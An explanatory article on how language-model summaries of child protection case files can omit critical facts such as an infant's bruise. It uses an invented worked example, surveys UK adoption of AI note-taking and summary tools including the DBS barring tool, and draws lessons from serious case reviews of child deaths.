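# Omission errors when language models summarise safeguarding and child protection case records

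## What is in a child protection file, and what counts as an omission from its summary?

Child protection is the branch of social work that deals with children whom someone is harming or may be harming. Child protection agencies keep a case file on each child or family, containing the case notes, referrals, assessments, minutes, emails and outside reports that accumulate after someone raises a concern. The files are long, and staff have begun to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to summarise them. These summaries can include false statements, but they can also leave out a fact that should have changed what the reader did next, such as an injury, an earlier referral or a parent's relapse. This second error is called an omission, and it can occur even when every sentence in the summary is true.

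### The file and its readers

According to O'Keefe's *Case recording in child protection* (2024), a file contains a running record of information and action, along with summaries, assessments, reviews and plans, and sometimes photographs, drawings or audio. Sheffield City Council's *Recording Policy and Guidelines* tells staff to log conversations, phone calls, visits, letters and emails, with the reasons for each decision. Surrey County Council's *Recording Policy and Guidelines* adds court reports, specialist assessments, education plans and health plans. So social workers write a good deal of the file, and doctors, police officers, teachers and health visitors (nurses who call on families with young children) write much of the rest.

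Child protection files vary widely in length. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, counted 52,748 case notes for 720 families at a large Canadian agency, a mean of 73 per family. In the 100 cases they read closely, notes averaged 252 words, or about 15,000 words a case. The total was roughly 5,000 words for cases that closed within five months and 30,000 for those open for 388 days or more. Reading 30,000 words takes about two hours, not counting any attached reports. A US study, *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022), drew on 9,719 entries about 310 families. Its longest set of notes exceeded 38,000 words after the researchers had removed the most common words. In Australia, the NSW Department of Communities and Justice warns people who grew up in care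 that their records may fill many volumes or only a handful of pages.

The length of a file matters more because the file rarely reads as one story. The US agency has seven specialist teams, and a family's file mixes notes from its case manager with notes from whichever team is working with the family. One note may cover all the siblings in a family, and a fact about the baby may be in an older child's record. O'Keefe cites an analysis of 114 records on 28 children in the north of England in which some children were not named individually and appeared only as part of a sibling group. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) puts US caseworkers' average experience in their posts at under two years, so the person reading a file is often not the person who wrote it.

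Files can also contain copied text. *Completing social work chronologies*, a Research in Practice guide, tells social workers not to copy full case notes into a chronology (a dated list of the significant events in a child's life), which suggests that some do. The same organisation's 2025 report for the English education ministry, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, describes files made up mostly of unstructured narrative from many sources. This narrative is often lengthy and descriptive, and important information can get lost in it.

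Several people need the gist of the file at short notice. Under Merton Council's *Chronology Guidance*, staff should produce a chronology at referral, at the start of an assessment, for legal planning, and when deciding whether to call a child protection conference, where agencies consider whether a child needs a formal protection plan. Luton Council points to the worker who takes over a family and must see the pattern of events quickly. A duty officer, who handles urgent calls when the child's own social worker is away, may have only minutes to read the file. The conference chair and, if the case reaches court, a judge will also read about the family before meeting them.

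### How a language model shortens a file

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. To get a summary, software gives the model the file's text and an instruction, such as "summarise this for a new social worker". The model then generates the summary one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the file, the instruction and the summary so far, and software picks one of the likelier pieces. The program doesn't list the important facts and check that the summary includes them unless someone builds in that step.

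The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, counting the instruction and its own output. Current models can easily fit an average Canadian case in their windows, but a file of many volumes may not fit. One remedy is retrieval, a search step that picks passages from the file and passes only those to the model. Retrieval makes very long files manageable, but it can also cause omissions. If a search for "concerns about parenting" misses the health visitor's note, the model never receives it, so even a model that summarises well will leave it out.

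### Omission, hallucination and softening

An omission is a fact in the source that matters for the summary's purpose but that the summary does not convey. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source does not support, such as a hospital admission that never happened. CELCIS's *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care* defines hallucination a little more loosely, as a confident wrong answer that sounds correct, and has no entry for omission.

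Softening is subtler, because the summary keeps the fact but makes it sound less serious or less certain than it did in the source. People softened facts in case files long before software did. O'Keefe reports an analysis of 38 serious case reviews (published inquiries into a child's death or serious harm) that found a practitioner had described a home smeared with dog faeces as "grubby". A model that summarises such a note faithfully will repeat the softened description, because the error is already in the file.

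An omission is information that is in the file but missing from the summary, so the definition does not cover what the file itself lacks. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) found that caseworkers choose which details to record and that legal constraints keep some critical details out of their notes. It also cites police reports from a single case in which one officer recorded that the house was in fair condition and had food, while another recorded that the same house was dirty and had none. A summary that includes only one of these reports is accurate to its source but omits the disagreement between them, which the reader needs to know about.

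### One baby's file

Sam is an invented boy, born on 2 February, whose file has eight entries. The last column gives each entry a severity grade, which rates how much harm could follow if a summary left the entry out. The grades use the colours that Research in Practice recommends for chronologies: red for high risk, amber for medium, and green for low risk or a strength.

| Date | Writer | Entry | Grade |
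|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Hospital | Born at full term, healthy weight; went home with both parents | Green |
| 20 February | GP | Mother reports low mood; GP starts treatment | Amber |
| 9 March | Police | Neighbour reported shouting; officers found father drunk, Sam asleep upstairs; no arrest | Amber |
| 30 March | Health visitor | Bruise 2 cm across on left cheek. Mother says he rolled onto a toy. Sam cannot yet roll or crawl | Red |
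| 7 April | Clinic | Parents did not bring Sam to his first immunisations | Amber |
| 21 April | Social worker | Home clean and warm; mother responds well to Sam; no marks seen on him | Green |
| 5 May | Family centre | Mother has attended all four parenting sessions | Green |
| 11 May | Social worker | Review form; repeats the text of the 21 April note | None |

Which of these belong in a summary depends on who will read it. Salience is how much a fact deserves a place in a summary written for a given purpose. A worker taking over the case wants everything except the pasted note, including the parenting sessions, which show what support the family has had and how the mother took it up. For a court chronology, the States of Guernsey's *Guide for Court Chronologies* tells social workers to edit the file chronology down to key events, leave out opinion and keep to the issue before the court.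 If the hearing is about whether somebody injured Sam, the chronology needs the bruise, the explanation and what he could physically do at eight weeks, but can probably leave out the parenting sessions. If a later hearing is about whether he can stay at home, leaving them out would be an omission.

The Ministry of Justice's *FPR Practice Direction No 6 of 2025 Update* (2025), in force in England and Wales since 2 March 2026, limits case summaries in care proceedings to six pages where practicable, and to what the hearing and the management of the case require. Each chronology entry should be one sentence if possible, with a reference to the page that supports it. The rules also exclude social services files from the court's bundle of papers by default, except for any assessment that a party relies on, though specific documents the court needs can be included. A judge may therefore have no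 easy way to notice what the summary omits.

Now suppose a model writes this handover summary for Sam's new social worker:

> Sam was born at full term on 2 February and went home with both parents. His mother's GP is treating her for low mood, and she has attended all four parenting sessions. In March a neighbour reported shouting, and police came to the home and found the father drunk. Sam missed his first immunisations in April. At the last visit the home was clean and warm, his mother responded well to him, and the social worker saw no marks on him.

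To score it, someone first draws up a fact inventory, a list of the facts a summary should convey, made from the file before reading the summary. Counting one fact per entry, the inventory for a handover has seven. The scorer then judges coverage, which is whether the summary conveys a given fact, for each of them. Two fractions follow:

**Precision** = statements in the summary that the file supports ÷ all statements in the summary

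**Recall** = inventory facts that the summary conveys ÷ all inventory facts

The summary draws on six entries and reports each correctly, so its precision is 6/6, or 100%. It conveys six of the seven inventory facts, so its recall is 6/7, or 86%. Both scores look good even though the summary omits the bruise.

A bruise is more worrying on an eight-week-old baby than on a crawling toddler. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Bruising in non-mobile infants* (2022) cites a systematic review that puts accidental bruising in babies who are not yet mobile at 0 to 1.3%. The Panel's own reading of the underlying studies gives a wider range of 0.6 to 5.3% on a single observation of babies not yet rolling or crawling, compared with up to 17% of those who crawl. The Panel often sees cases in which a young infant had a minor bruise before the serious injury or death. Clinicians speak of sentinel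 injuries, which Safer Care Victoria's *Bruising on immobile infant* describes as minor visible injuries, unexplained or implausibly explained, that sometimes come before severe abuse. None of this proves that anyone hurt Sam, and the Panel opposes automatic child protection investigations that skip an initial look at the circumstances. In every such case, it recommends a review by a suitably expert health professional and a discussion between agencies. Sam's file shows neither, and a new worker relying on the summary has no reason to ask for them.

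A shorter summary that drops the birth, the parenting sessions and the home visit but keeps the other four facts has a lower recall, 4/7 or 57%, but is much safer. Weighting the facts by severity shows this. If a red fact counts 10, an amber one 3 and a green one 1, the whole inventory is worth 22. The first summary then scores 12/22, or 55%, and the shorter one 19/22, or 86%. The weights are arbitrary, but the ranking hardly depends on them, because the shorter summary scores higher whenever the bruise counts for more than three green facts combined.

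Grading entries one at a time can also miss patterns. A missed immunisation is amber, but it is more worrying if it is the fourth missed appointment in a row. In its *Chronologies Guidance*, City of York Council asks staff to consider each new entry against the earlier ones, including the number of missed appointments, emergency department visits, police call-outs and injuries over time. A summary can lose such a pattern by omitting entries that would not be graded red on their own.

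Here is a second summary. It keeps the first three sentences and ends differently:

> In March the health visitor noted a small mark on his cheek, which his mother said he got by rolling onto a toy. At the last visit the home was clean and warm, his mother responded well to him, and the social worker saw no marks on him.

The sentence reduces the bruise to a small mark. Worse, it gives the mother's explanation without the observation that Sam could not roll, which contradicts that explanation. The Surrey Safeguarding Children Partnership's *A Multi-agency Protocol for the Management of Actual or Suspected bruising* tells staff never to interpret a bruise in isolation from, among other things, the child's developmental stage and the explanation given. By that standard, the risk indicator (a recorded fact that bears on whether a child is being harmed or may be) is the combination of injury,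 developmental stage and explanation. A lenient scorer, who asks only whether the summary mentions the injury, would award 7/7, while a strict one would stay at 6/7. Recall therefore depends on the scorer's judgement of how much of an indicator a summary must include.

### Why an omission is hard to see

A hallucinated claim appears in the summary, so the new worker can check it. If she doubts that the police came in March, she can look for the police report, and if there isn't one she has found the error. She can't check for the bruise in the same way, because the summary doesn't mention it. An automatic check of each statement against the file would also pass the first summary, because all its statements are correct. To find the omission she would have to read the file, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing.

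An accurate sentence can also hide an omission. "The social worker saw no marks on him" is true of 21 April, but a bruise from 30 March would probably have faded by then, so the sentence reassures the reader about the injury that the summary left out.

### The cost of keeping everything

A summary that reproduced the whole file would omit nothing and score 100% on both precision and recall, but it would not help the reader. Nearly all practice guidance warns against including too much. York warns against chronologies so detailed that important issues or patterns disappear in them, and the Government of Jersey says that a chronology containing every piece of information loses its impact. Older official advice differed on how much to include. Research in Practice cites both Lord Laming's call for "comprehensive" chronologies, made in 2003 after his inquiry into the killing of eight-year-old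 Victoria Climbié, and the request ten years later from Sir James Munby, a senior family judge, for a "succinct summary".

A nervous agency might tell its model to leave nothing out and get back four pages on Sam, with the bruise on page three between the immunisation letter and the parenting sessions. This is not an omission by the definition above, because the summary includes the bruise, but a duty officer with five minutes could still miss it. Recall therefore means little without a limit on length. A shorter summary that opened with the bruise, Sam's age and the implausible explanation would serve Sam better than a complete one that mentioned them late.

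## Who uses language models to summarise safeguarding records, and what testing has been published?

Social work agencies use language models to write notes of meetings that a worker has recorded, to produce summaries or chronologies of existing files, and to write first drafts of assessments and reports. As of late 2026, their use for meeting notes is common in Britain. Examples of their use to summarise whole files are harder to find, and the best-documented tool that does this is still officially in development.

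### Three uses

With a note-taking tool, the social worker records a visit, speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note, usually under the headings of a standard template. These products are commonly called "digital scribes" (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*). Like the model that summarised Sam's eight entries, a file-summarising tool works from existing documents, many of them written by people the reader has never met.

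Drafting tools write the text of a form or report for a worker to correct. In practice they overlap with note-taking tools. System C, a software supplier, sells FormFlow, which captures a conversation and helps the worker fill in the relevant form from it. The company says in *AI in social care* that FormFlow does not generate or infer assessment content or make decisions about risk or next steps.

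Notes that digital scribes produce from recorded meetings also go into the file, so a later summary of the file can inherit their omissions. Suppose the health visitor who saw Sam's bruise had used a scribe, and the note kept the bruise and the mother's explanation but left out the remark that he could not yet roll. A later summary could include everything in that note and still mislead the new worker, and anyone comparing the summary with the file would find no omission. As an invented example, if scribes keep 90% of the facts from a visit and file summaries keep 90% of those, the reader gets only 81% of them, although each tool scores 90% when tested alone.

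### How common each use is

CARE, a Christian charity, reports in its briefing *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the social effects of AI, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. England has 153 councils with social care duties, so at most a little over half of them were in that count. Meers and colleagues describe dozens of English councils as still piloting the tools. Both can be right, because a council that has bought licences for one team would count as both a user and a pilot. Parker's *Transcribing trust* (2025) names products including Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, which the UK government's AI unit offers to councils.

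CARE also reports that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through a platform called Accurx, though some may not use it. GPs write part of many children's files, so software may already have condensed some facts before the council receives them.

Use is patchier than the headline number suggests. techUK, the trade body for technology companies, told the English education ministry in 2026 that AI in children's social care was still in an early, exploratory phase. Its members include suppliers of these tools, who have little reason to understate sales. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, published by the regulator Social Work England, found that generative AI was the most common kind of AI in use and that employers differed in their approach to AI. Tools built specially for social work were at the early-adopter stage, and many care providers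 could not afford them. A worker without one may use a general chatbot instead, which leaves the agency with no particular product to test.

Officials were still finding out who used which AI tools. In 2026, the Department for Education issued a call for evidence that asked councils which tools they had bought from outside suppliers. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) drew on discussions with suppliers and councils in July and August, as part of government-funded work to identify new uses and risks.

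In Scotland, the Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC), which regulates the care workforce, has been developing guidance on AI and surveying how the sector uses it. The SSSC's *Safe use of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Magic Notes as common tools. Scottish councils took part in the Ada Lovelace Institute's research, and one of the Institute's researchers joined a service director from Dumfries and Galloway Council for CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*.

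In Ontario, Canada, the social work regulator OCSWSSW published *Practice Notes* in October 2026 because its registrants kept asking how they could use AI. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT while drafting a court report, and the state's information regulator investigated. So workers in both places have these tools or want them, but registrants' questions and a single investigation cannot show how many agencies use them, or whether they use them on whole files.

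### The case for adoption

Supporters of using language models start their argument from the burden of paperwork. Research in Practice wrote its 2025 report on AI in case recording for a national group set up to reduce unnecessary workload. The report separates the function of social work from its overheads, which include communication, process and retrieving information. On this view, typing and searching through old notes take up time that social workers could spend with families.

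Ministers published guidance on AI in social care on 20 November 2026. In the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), the children's minister, Josh MacAlister, also argued that less administration would mean more time listening to children and working with families. The announcement recommends AI for summarising case notes, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support, so the government is promoting file summaries as well as meeting notes.

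Summaries could also make children safer. A duty officer with ten minutes cannot read a 30,000-word file, and without a summary she might read only the latest few entries. A summary that omits some facts but mentions a referral from two years ago could serve the child better than that. A fair comparison would therefore be between summaries and what busy staff manage to read now.

The government's main figures come from a pilot in adult social care at Swindon Borough Council:

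| Task | Before | With the AI tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation for a Care Act assessment (of an adult's care needs) | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 67% |
| Writing up the assessment | 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 63% |
| Both together | 5.5 hours | 2 hours | 64% |

The Department of Health and Social Care also reports that administrative time fell by 63% overall, and that the tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language is not English. Saving three and a half hours per assessment makes a large difference to a short-staffed service.

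The first row of the table is odd because the promise is more time with people, yet the pilot counts an hour less of conversation as a benefit. The lost hour may have been mostly pauses for note-taking. If some of it was listening, the person had less chance to mention something important, and a summary can't recover information that nobody heard. The published figures measure time but not omissions. They don't show whether the faster assessments contained the same facts as the slower ones, or how much of the remaining hour and a half is spent checking the draft.

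The announcement's other example, Peterborough's assistant Hey Geraldine, answers staff questions using an experienced occupational therapist's knowledge, and doesn't summarise files. It has answered more than 1,200 questions, saving about 15 minutes on each, or some 300 hours in all.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The institute published its study of transcription tools, *Scribe and Prejudice?*, in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for adult social care, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. The interviews covered adults' and children's services.

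Many of the social workers were enthusiastic and said they were already saving time. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that councils' evaluations of the tools centred on efficiency, and that the institute found current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". An evaluation of efficiency can show how long a note took to write, but not whether it left out a child's disclosure.

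The errors found in the research could cause harm. According to CARE, some official records contained false warnings that a person was thinking of suicide. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's broader finding that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" in official records. It also quotes the finding that workers differed widely in how reliable they thought the tools were, and in what they understood by a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the output before anyone relies on it. Workers could therefore have checked two notes from the same product to very different extents before adding them to the file.

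The interviews are good evidence that errors occur, but they can't show how often. That would require counting notes with and without errors, and the study didn't measure omissions. Workers probably under-report omissions in particular, because they have to remember a remark to notice that the note has dropped it, perhaps after three more visits that day. They could check the recording if the agency keeps it, but replaying an hour-long meeting would use up roughly the time the tool was meant to save.

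The institute does not oppose the technology. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, provided regulation, testing and guidance improve.

### The Disclosure and Barring Service's summary tool

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a British government body, already uses a language model on safeguarding documents at scale. It keeps the lists of people legally barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Almost 110,000 people are on the lists, and the DBS added 6,431 last year. Cases arrive as referrals, which employers in certain kinds of work are legally required to make. The documents concern an adult's conduct rather than a family's history, so findings about them apply only partly to child protection files. The task is similar, though, because both involve finding the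 facts that bear on risk in papers by several writers.

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) said in its 2025-26 business plan that it would use AI to free up staff to make more timely barring decisions. In October 2026 it published an entry for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool in the register where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026), a critical commentary, quotes the entry at length.

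The tool reads the evidence documents in a referral and produces a PDF of key information, citing the source document for each point. For every referral made through the online portal, the PDF is automatically attached to the case when a caseworker first opens it at triage. The DBS says caseworkers still review the evidence and make all the decisions.

Three models each handle a different step, and a fact can be lost at any step. The failures in the last column are illustrations, not reported incidents.

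| Step | Model | What it does | How a fact could drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | Nvidia Nemotron Nano 12B | Describes images in words | The caption for a photograph mentions a child's arm but not the marks on it |
| Search | Amazon Titan Embedding v2 | Turns passages into lists of numbers, so that software can find those closest in meaning to a query | An earlier complaint is in unusual wording, and the search ranks it too low |
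| Writing | OpenAI GPT OSS 120B | Writes the summary from the material supplied | The model receives the complaint and leaves it out |

The DBS lists "inaccuracies, omissions or unsupported conclusions" among the risks. Its safeguards are citations, grounding controls, automated reasoning checks, mandatory human verification and sampling of summaries for quality. The reasoning checks test whether a response follows from the available evidence, and the grounding checks test whether it stays within the passages that the search returned. As Illingworth points out, neither can detect a page that the search missed. Citations only help readers check facts that are already in the summary. Catching omissions therefore depends on the two human measures, verification and sampling.

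The DBS requires staff to read each case in full, and they appear to have enough time to do so. About 16 triage staff handle some 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. Over 21 working days that is three or four a day, which allows about two hours per case if they do nothing else. The redacted cases in the DBS's tests ran to as many as 60 pages, which would take a little over an hour and a half to read at 400 words a page, and many referrals may be much shorter. But a summary saves little reading time for a caseworker who also reads the full case, so caseworkers who want to save time will be tempted to skip some of the reading. The DBS lists over-reliance as a separate risk, which it addresses through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance.

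Testing used invented data first, then 15 redacted training cases, then roughly 140 real cases. Illingworth reports that nobody has published an accuracy figure, so there is no public omission rate either. The Home Office, by contrast, has published an evaluation of a tool that summarises asylum interviews.

Even if reviewers had compared all 140 summaries with the full documents and found no serious omissions, the test could not have ruled out a true rate of about 2% by the usual statistical standard. At a rate of 2.1%, a sample of 140 would contain no serious omissions about one time in twenty (0.979¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 1,200 cases a month, that rate would produce about 25 summaries with a serious omission, though a caseworker who read the documents would catch some of these. If only 15 cases were checked and none had a serious omission, the corresponding limit would be 18%.

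The barring process is also more likely to catch false statements than omissions. A person whom the DBS is minded to bar receives a letter with the information it relies on, and has eight weeks to respond. They have good reason to challenge any false statement in the letter. If the summary leaves out an allegation and a caseworker closes the case at triage as a result, the DBS sends no letter, and nobody outside it has a similar chance to notice the omission.

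Illingworth concludes that language models should not be used to sift this material. That goes further than the evidence, which includes no count of allegations missed with the tool or under the previous process. The DBS could produce both counts from the 140 cases if its staff recorded what they found in the documents before opening the summaries.

### Who answers for a wrong record

Professional bodies hold individual workers responsible for how they use AI. SSSC's *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) states: "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." The principles, which the SSSC adapted from a 2025 Welsh guide, tell workers to check AI recommendations before acting on them and never to use AI as their only source of information about someone they support. Taken literally, that last rule forbids a duty officer from relying on an AI summary alone.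 Local procedures in England are similar. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), from the procedures manual for adult services in Sutton, applies Social Work England's existing accountability standard to the use of AI.

Suppliers agree. System C says that practitioners who use FormFlow remain responsible for the record's "accuracy and completeness". Completeness is harder to check, especially when the person signing off the summary did not write the file and has no memory of the events to compare it with. The social workers in the Ada Lovelace study nonetheless assumed full responsibility for what the tools produced.

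The Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly issued the new English guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). It covers children's as well as adults' social care and addresses local authorities first. It is non-statutory, and the two departments call it foundational and expect to add to it. At its launch, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". In its *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026), the Scottish Government describes the mix of general and sector-specific law that organisations face as complex and still changing.

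Trowler's point applies to omissions because the agency controls most of their causes. Managers choose the product, set the length of its summaries and decide how many cases each worker carries. A social worker can't see which passages a search step discarded, and she can't give herself extra time to look for them. If regulators discipline her for missing a bruise that the summary left out, but nobody asks how the agency tested the tool, the next worker will face the same problem.

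People still disagree about how far regulators should spell out social workers' duties. In Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, participants in a discussion asked whether guidance could address problems before they became fitness-to-practise cases. Others worried that prescriptive guidance would contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own practice. For example, a rule such as "read every police and health report yourself before you sign" would tell a social worker exactly what to check, but if the summary omitted a fact from a school report, she could fairly reply that she had followed the rule.

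## What have reviews of child deaths and serious harm found about lost information?

Important facts failed to reach the people who needed them long before agencies used language models. Much of the evidence comes from practice reviews, which in England were called serious case reviews until 2018-19. Reviewers trace what each agency knew and when, so their reports show which kinds of fact go missing and at what point. An agency can use these reports as a starting point for deciding what its summaries must never leave out.

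### How a practice review works

When a child in England dies or suffers serious harm, and the council knows or suspects abuse or neglect, it must notify the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, the independent national body that oversees reviews of such cases. The council, the police and the health service then carry out a rapid review, normally within 15 working days. If they think there is more to learn, they commission a fuller local review, and the Panel can order a national one when a case raises wider issues. Reviewers collect records from every agency, usually talk to staff and relatives, and publish an account with recommendations. The reviews are meant to draw lessons from the case, while courts and professional regulators deal with blame.

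The *Child Safeguarding Review Panel annual report 2023 to 2024* covers 330 rapid reviews and 82 local reviews, and warns that councils may not report every incident they should. Deaths made up 46% of that year's notifications, and 36% concerned babies under one.

These cases are a tiny and unusual group. The Department for Education's *Serious incident notifications* (2026) puts the rate at about one notification for every 34,000 children in England. Because reviewers choose cases by how they ended, they can't work out how well any fact predicts harm. Suppose an agency works with 10,000 families and ten cases end in serious harm. Eight of those ten families had missed appointments, but so had 3,000 of the others. Anyone who read only the ten reviews would find missed appointments in 80% of them. But among all 3,008 families who missed appointments, eight cases ended in serious harm, or one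 in 376.

Hindsight causes a different problem. A reviewer has all the records in one place and knows which bruise came before the fatal injury, while the social worker had only some of the records and perhaps 20 other families. The British Association of Social Workers criticises reasoning from hindsight in *Focus on what went wrong isn't making child protection safer*. Its example is Lord Laming's remark that Victoria Climbié's social workers needed only "to do the simple things properly". The article points out that this amounts to saying they went wrong because they didn't do what they should have done, without explaining why they didn't do it.

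*Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work*, an analysis of 45 inquiry reports, found no criticism of social workers in 42% of them. Reviews are most reliable on matters of record, such as who wrote a fact down, when, and who received it. They can't show how often facts are lost, because nobody holds a review when a worker spots an old referral in time.

### Victoria Climbié: a letter that left out the injuries

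Victoria Climbié died in London in February 2000, after months of abuse by her great-aunt, Marie-Thérèse Kouao, and Kouao's boyfriend, Carl Manning. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Victoria Climbié dies*, Lord Laming's inquiry counted at least 12 chances for agencies to save her.

One of them came in July 1999, when her childminder's daughter took her to the Central Middlesex Hospital. The doctors who first examined her recorded numerous marks and suspected that someone had injured her deliberately. The police took her into protection. The next day, a consultant decided that the marks came from scabies, a skin infestation that makes people scratch. A junior doctor then wrote to Brent social services that scabies explained the scratch marks and that this was no longer a child protection issue. In the same letter, the doctor asked for help because the family was homeless and Victoria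 was not at school.

The first doctors' findings were in the hospital notes but not in the letter. Brent's social workers saw the case as a housing and schooling problem. Victoria went back to Kouao, and nine days later she was in another hospital with scalds to her head and face. The consultant told the inquiry that she had not ruled out physical abuse, but nothing in the letter indicated this.

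The letter was in effect a short summary of a hospital record. It reported the consultant's diagnosis correctly but omitted the findings that had made two other doctors doubt an innocent explanation.

### Arthur Labinjo-Hughes: photographs that stopped with the police

Arthur, who was six, died in Solihull in June 2020. A jury convicted his father's partner, Emma Tustin, of murder and his father of manslaughter. The Panel examined his death and Star Hobson's in a national review, *Child Protection in England* (2022).

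In April 2020 Arthur's grandmother reported bruises on his back. A social worker and a support worker visited the next day, saw faint bruising, accepted that it came from rough play with another child, and had no safeguarding concerns. Arthur's uncle sent the police the family's photographs, in which the bruises looked much worse, but they never reached the multi-agency safeguarding hub (MASH), the team in which council, police and health staff jointly screen reports about children.

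Anyone at the hub who looked up the case would therefore have found a record of a recent visit by two workers who had seen the child and were satisfied. Even a perfect summary of the hub's records would have contained the same account.

### Star Hobson: five warnings, each explained away

Star was 16 months old when her mother's partner, Savannah Brockhill, murdered her in Bradford in September 2020. Relatives and friends had made five referrals to children's services that year, some about bruises. Star's mother and Brockhill offered an explanation each time, and said the relatives were making trouble because they disliked the two women's relationship. Professionals came to treat the referrals as malicious.

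This information reached the people who had to decide, but workers missed its significance because they judged each referral separately and each had an innocent explanation. It is less likely that several people would independently invent similar concerns about the same toddler than that one person would. The BBC's *Star Hobson and Arthur Labinjo-Hughes* quotes the national review's finding that professionals too often "disregarded" the two families' concerns.

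### Sara Sharif: a history that lost its force over ten years

Sara was ten when she died in Surrey in August 2023. A jury convicted her father, Urfan Sharif, and her stepmother, Beinash Batool, of murdering her. The local review of her death came out in November 2025.

Her father's violence was on record from the start. Local Government Lawyer's *Where children's guardian and social workers have opposing views* (2025) reports that in the first months of Sara's life, the council's social workers wanted to remove her from her parents for her safety. The plan changed after the first court hearings. In such cases the court appoints an expert, the children's guardian, to represent the child's interests, and social workers told the reviewers that "the views of the children's guardian took precedence". In 2019 a family court decided that Sara should live with her father. The reviewers concluded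 that nearly every professional involved had overlooked or underestimated his history of abusing his partners.

In March 2023 Sara's school told the council about bruises on her face, and council staff closed the referral within days. *Council staff visited wrong house before Sara Sharif's murder* (Eichler, 2025) reports that the reviewers found the council's information-gathering inadequate. A worker who read only the more recent entries would have seen that a court had trusted the father with his daughter, but not that the council had originally wanted to remove her ten years earlier.

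The reviewers want family court judges to get a summary of the points on which the guardian and the council disagree. A summary of only the agreed plan would have been accurate, but Sara's judge would not have learned from it that the people who first assessed Sara thought home was unsafe.

### Patterns across many reviews

Eileen Munro, a social work academic, looked for patterns in all 45 child abuse inquiry reports published in Britain between 1973 and 1994. In *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, Munro (1999) found that the mistakes were predictable from what psychologists know about how people simplify hard judgements. Professionals assessed risk on a narrow range of evidence, favouring whatever was readily available and overlooking significant facts that other professionals knew. They also favoured facts that were vivid, concrete or emotionally arousing, and those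 they learned first or last.

These habits make important facts in a case file easy to miss. The decisive fact may be a dull sentence written by a stranger, two-thirds of the way through the file, competing for the worker's attention with a home visit they made yesterday. Munro's other main finding suggests that better summaries may not be enough to solve the problem. Professionals were slow to change their minds about a family even as evidence against their view mounted, and they examined new information more critically when it contradicted what they already believed.

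In a later article, *Improving practice*, Munro (2005) reports that 75% of these inquiries blamed professional error for a significant part of the failure to see the risk. Since 42% did not criticise social workers, at least 17% of the reports, or about eight, found serious errors without criticising social workers. Doctors, police officers, teachers or managers presumably made those errors. A social work summary will therefore depend partly on how well other professions recorded facts and passed them on.

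The English government commissioned nine national analyses of serious case reviews, covering 1998 to 2019. For one of them, *Analysing child deaths and serious injury through abuse and neglect*, Brandon, Belderson and colleagues used 161 reviews from 2003 to 2005 and examined 47 in more depth. Among the families with long-standing neglect, they identified what they called "start again syndrome", in which each worker sets the family's history aside and begins afresh.

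According to Community Care's account of the findings, these families' histories were complex, confusing and overwhelming, and some workers felt helpless or afraid. Concentrating on the present made the work manageable. Suppose a mother has had three support plans, and each time the home improved for two months and then got worse. A new worker who starts again sees a dirty home and a willing parent and sensibly offers a support plan, but she would probably think differently if she knew about the previous three.

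The syndrome matters because neglect is so common in these cases. Brandon, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic analysis of neglect in serious case reviews in England*, found neglect in 60% of 139 reviews from 2009 to 2011, or about 83 children's cases. The evidence of neglect is mostly a pattern repeated across entries, rarely a single alarming one, so a worker who starts again discards it.

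The last of the nine analyses, *Learning for the future*, covered 235 reviews from April 2017 to September 2019. *Serious case reviews 1998 to 2019* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), a companion report by the same research team, looks back over the whole series and lists "continuities" first in its subtitle. Laming's main findings had also repeated those of earlier inquiries. In October 2026 the Panel was still publishing guidance on what it calls "persistent themes" (Powell, *Persistent themes in safeguarding reviews*).

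The Panel's latest annual report, for 2024-25, has a similar emphasis. Babies under one accounted for a third of all serious incidents, according to EdCentral's *Babies account for most serious safeguarding incidents in England*. The Safeguarding and Domestic Abuse Sector Podcast's *The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) takes from the report the lesson that practitioners must look beyond individual presenting concerns. It also gives a 21% fall in notifications. The fall may not mean that fewer children came to harm, given the Panel's earlier worry about under-reporting.

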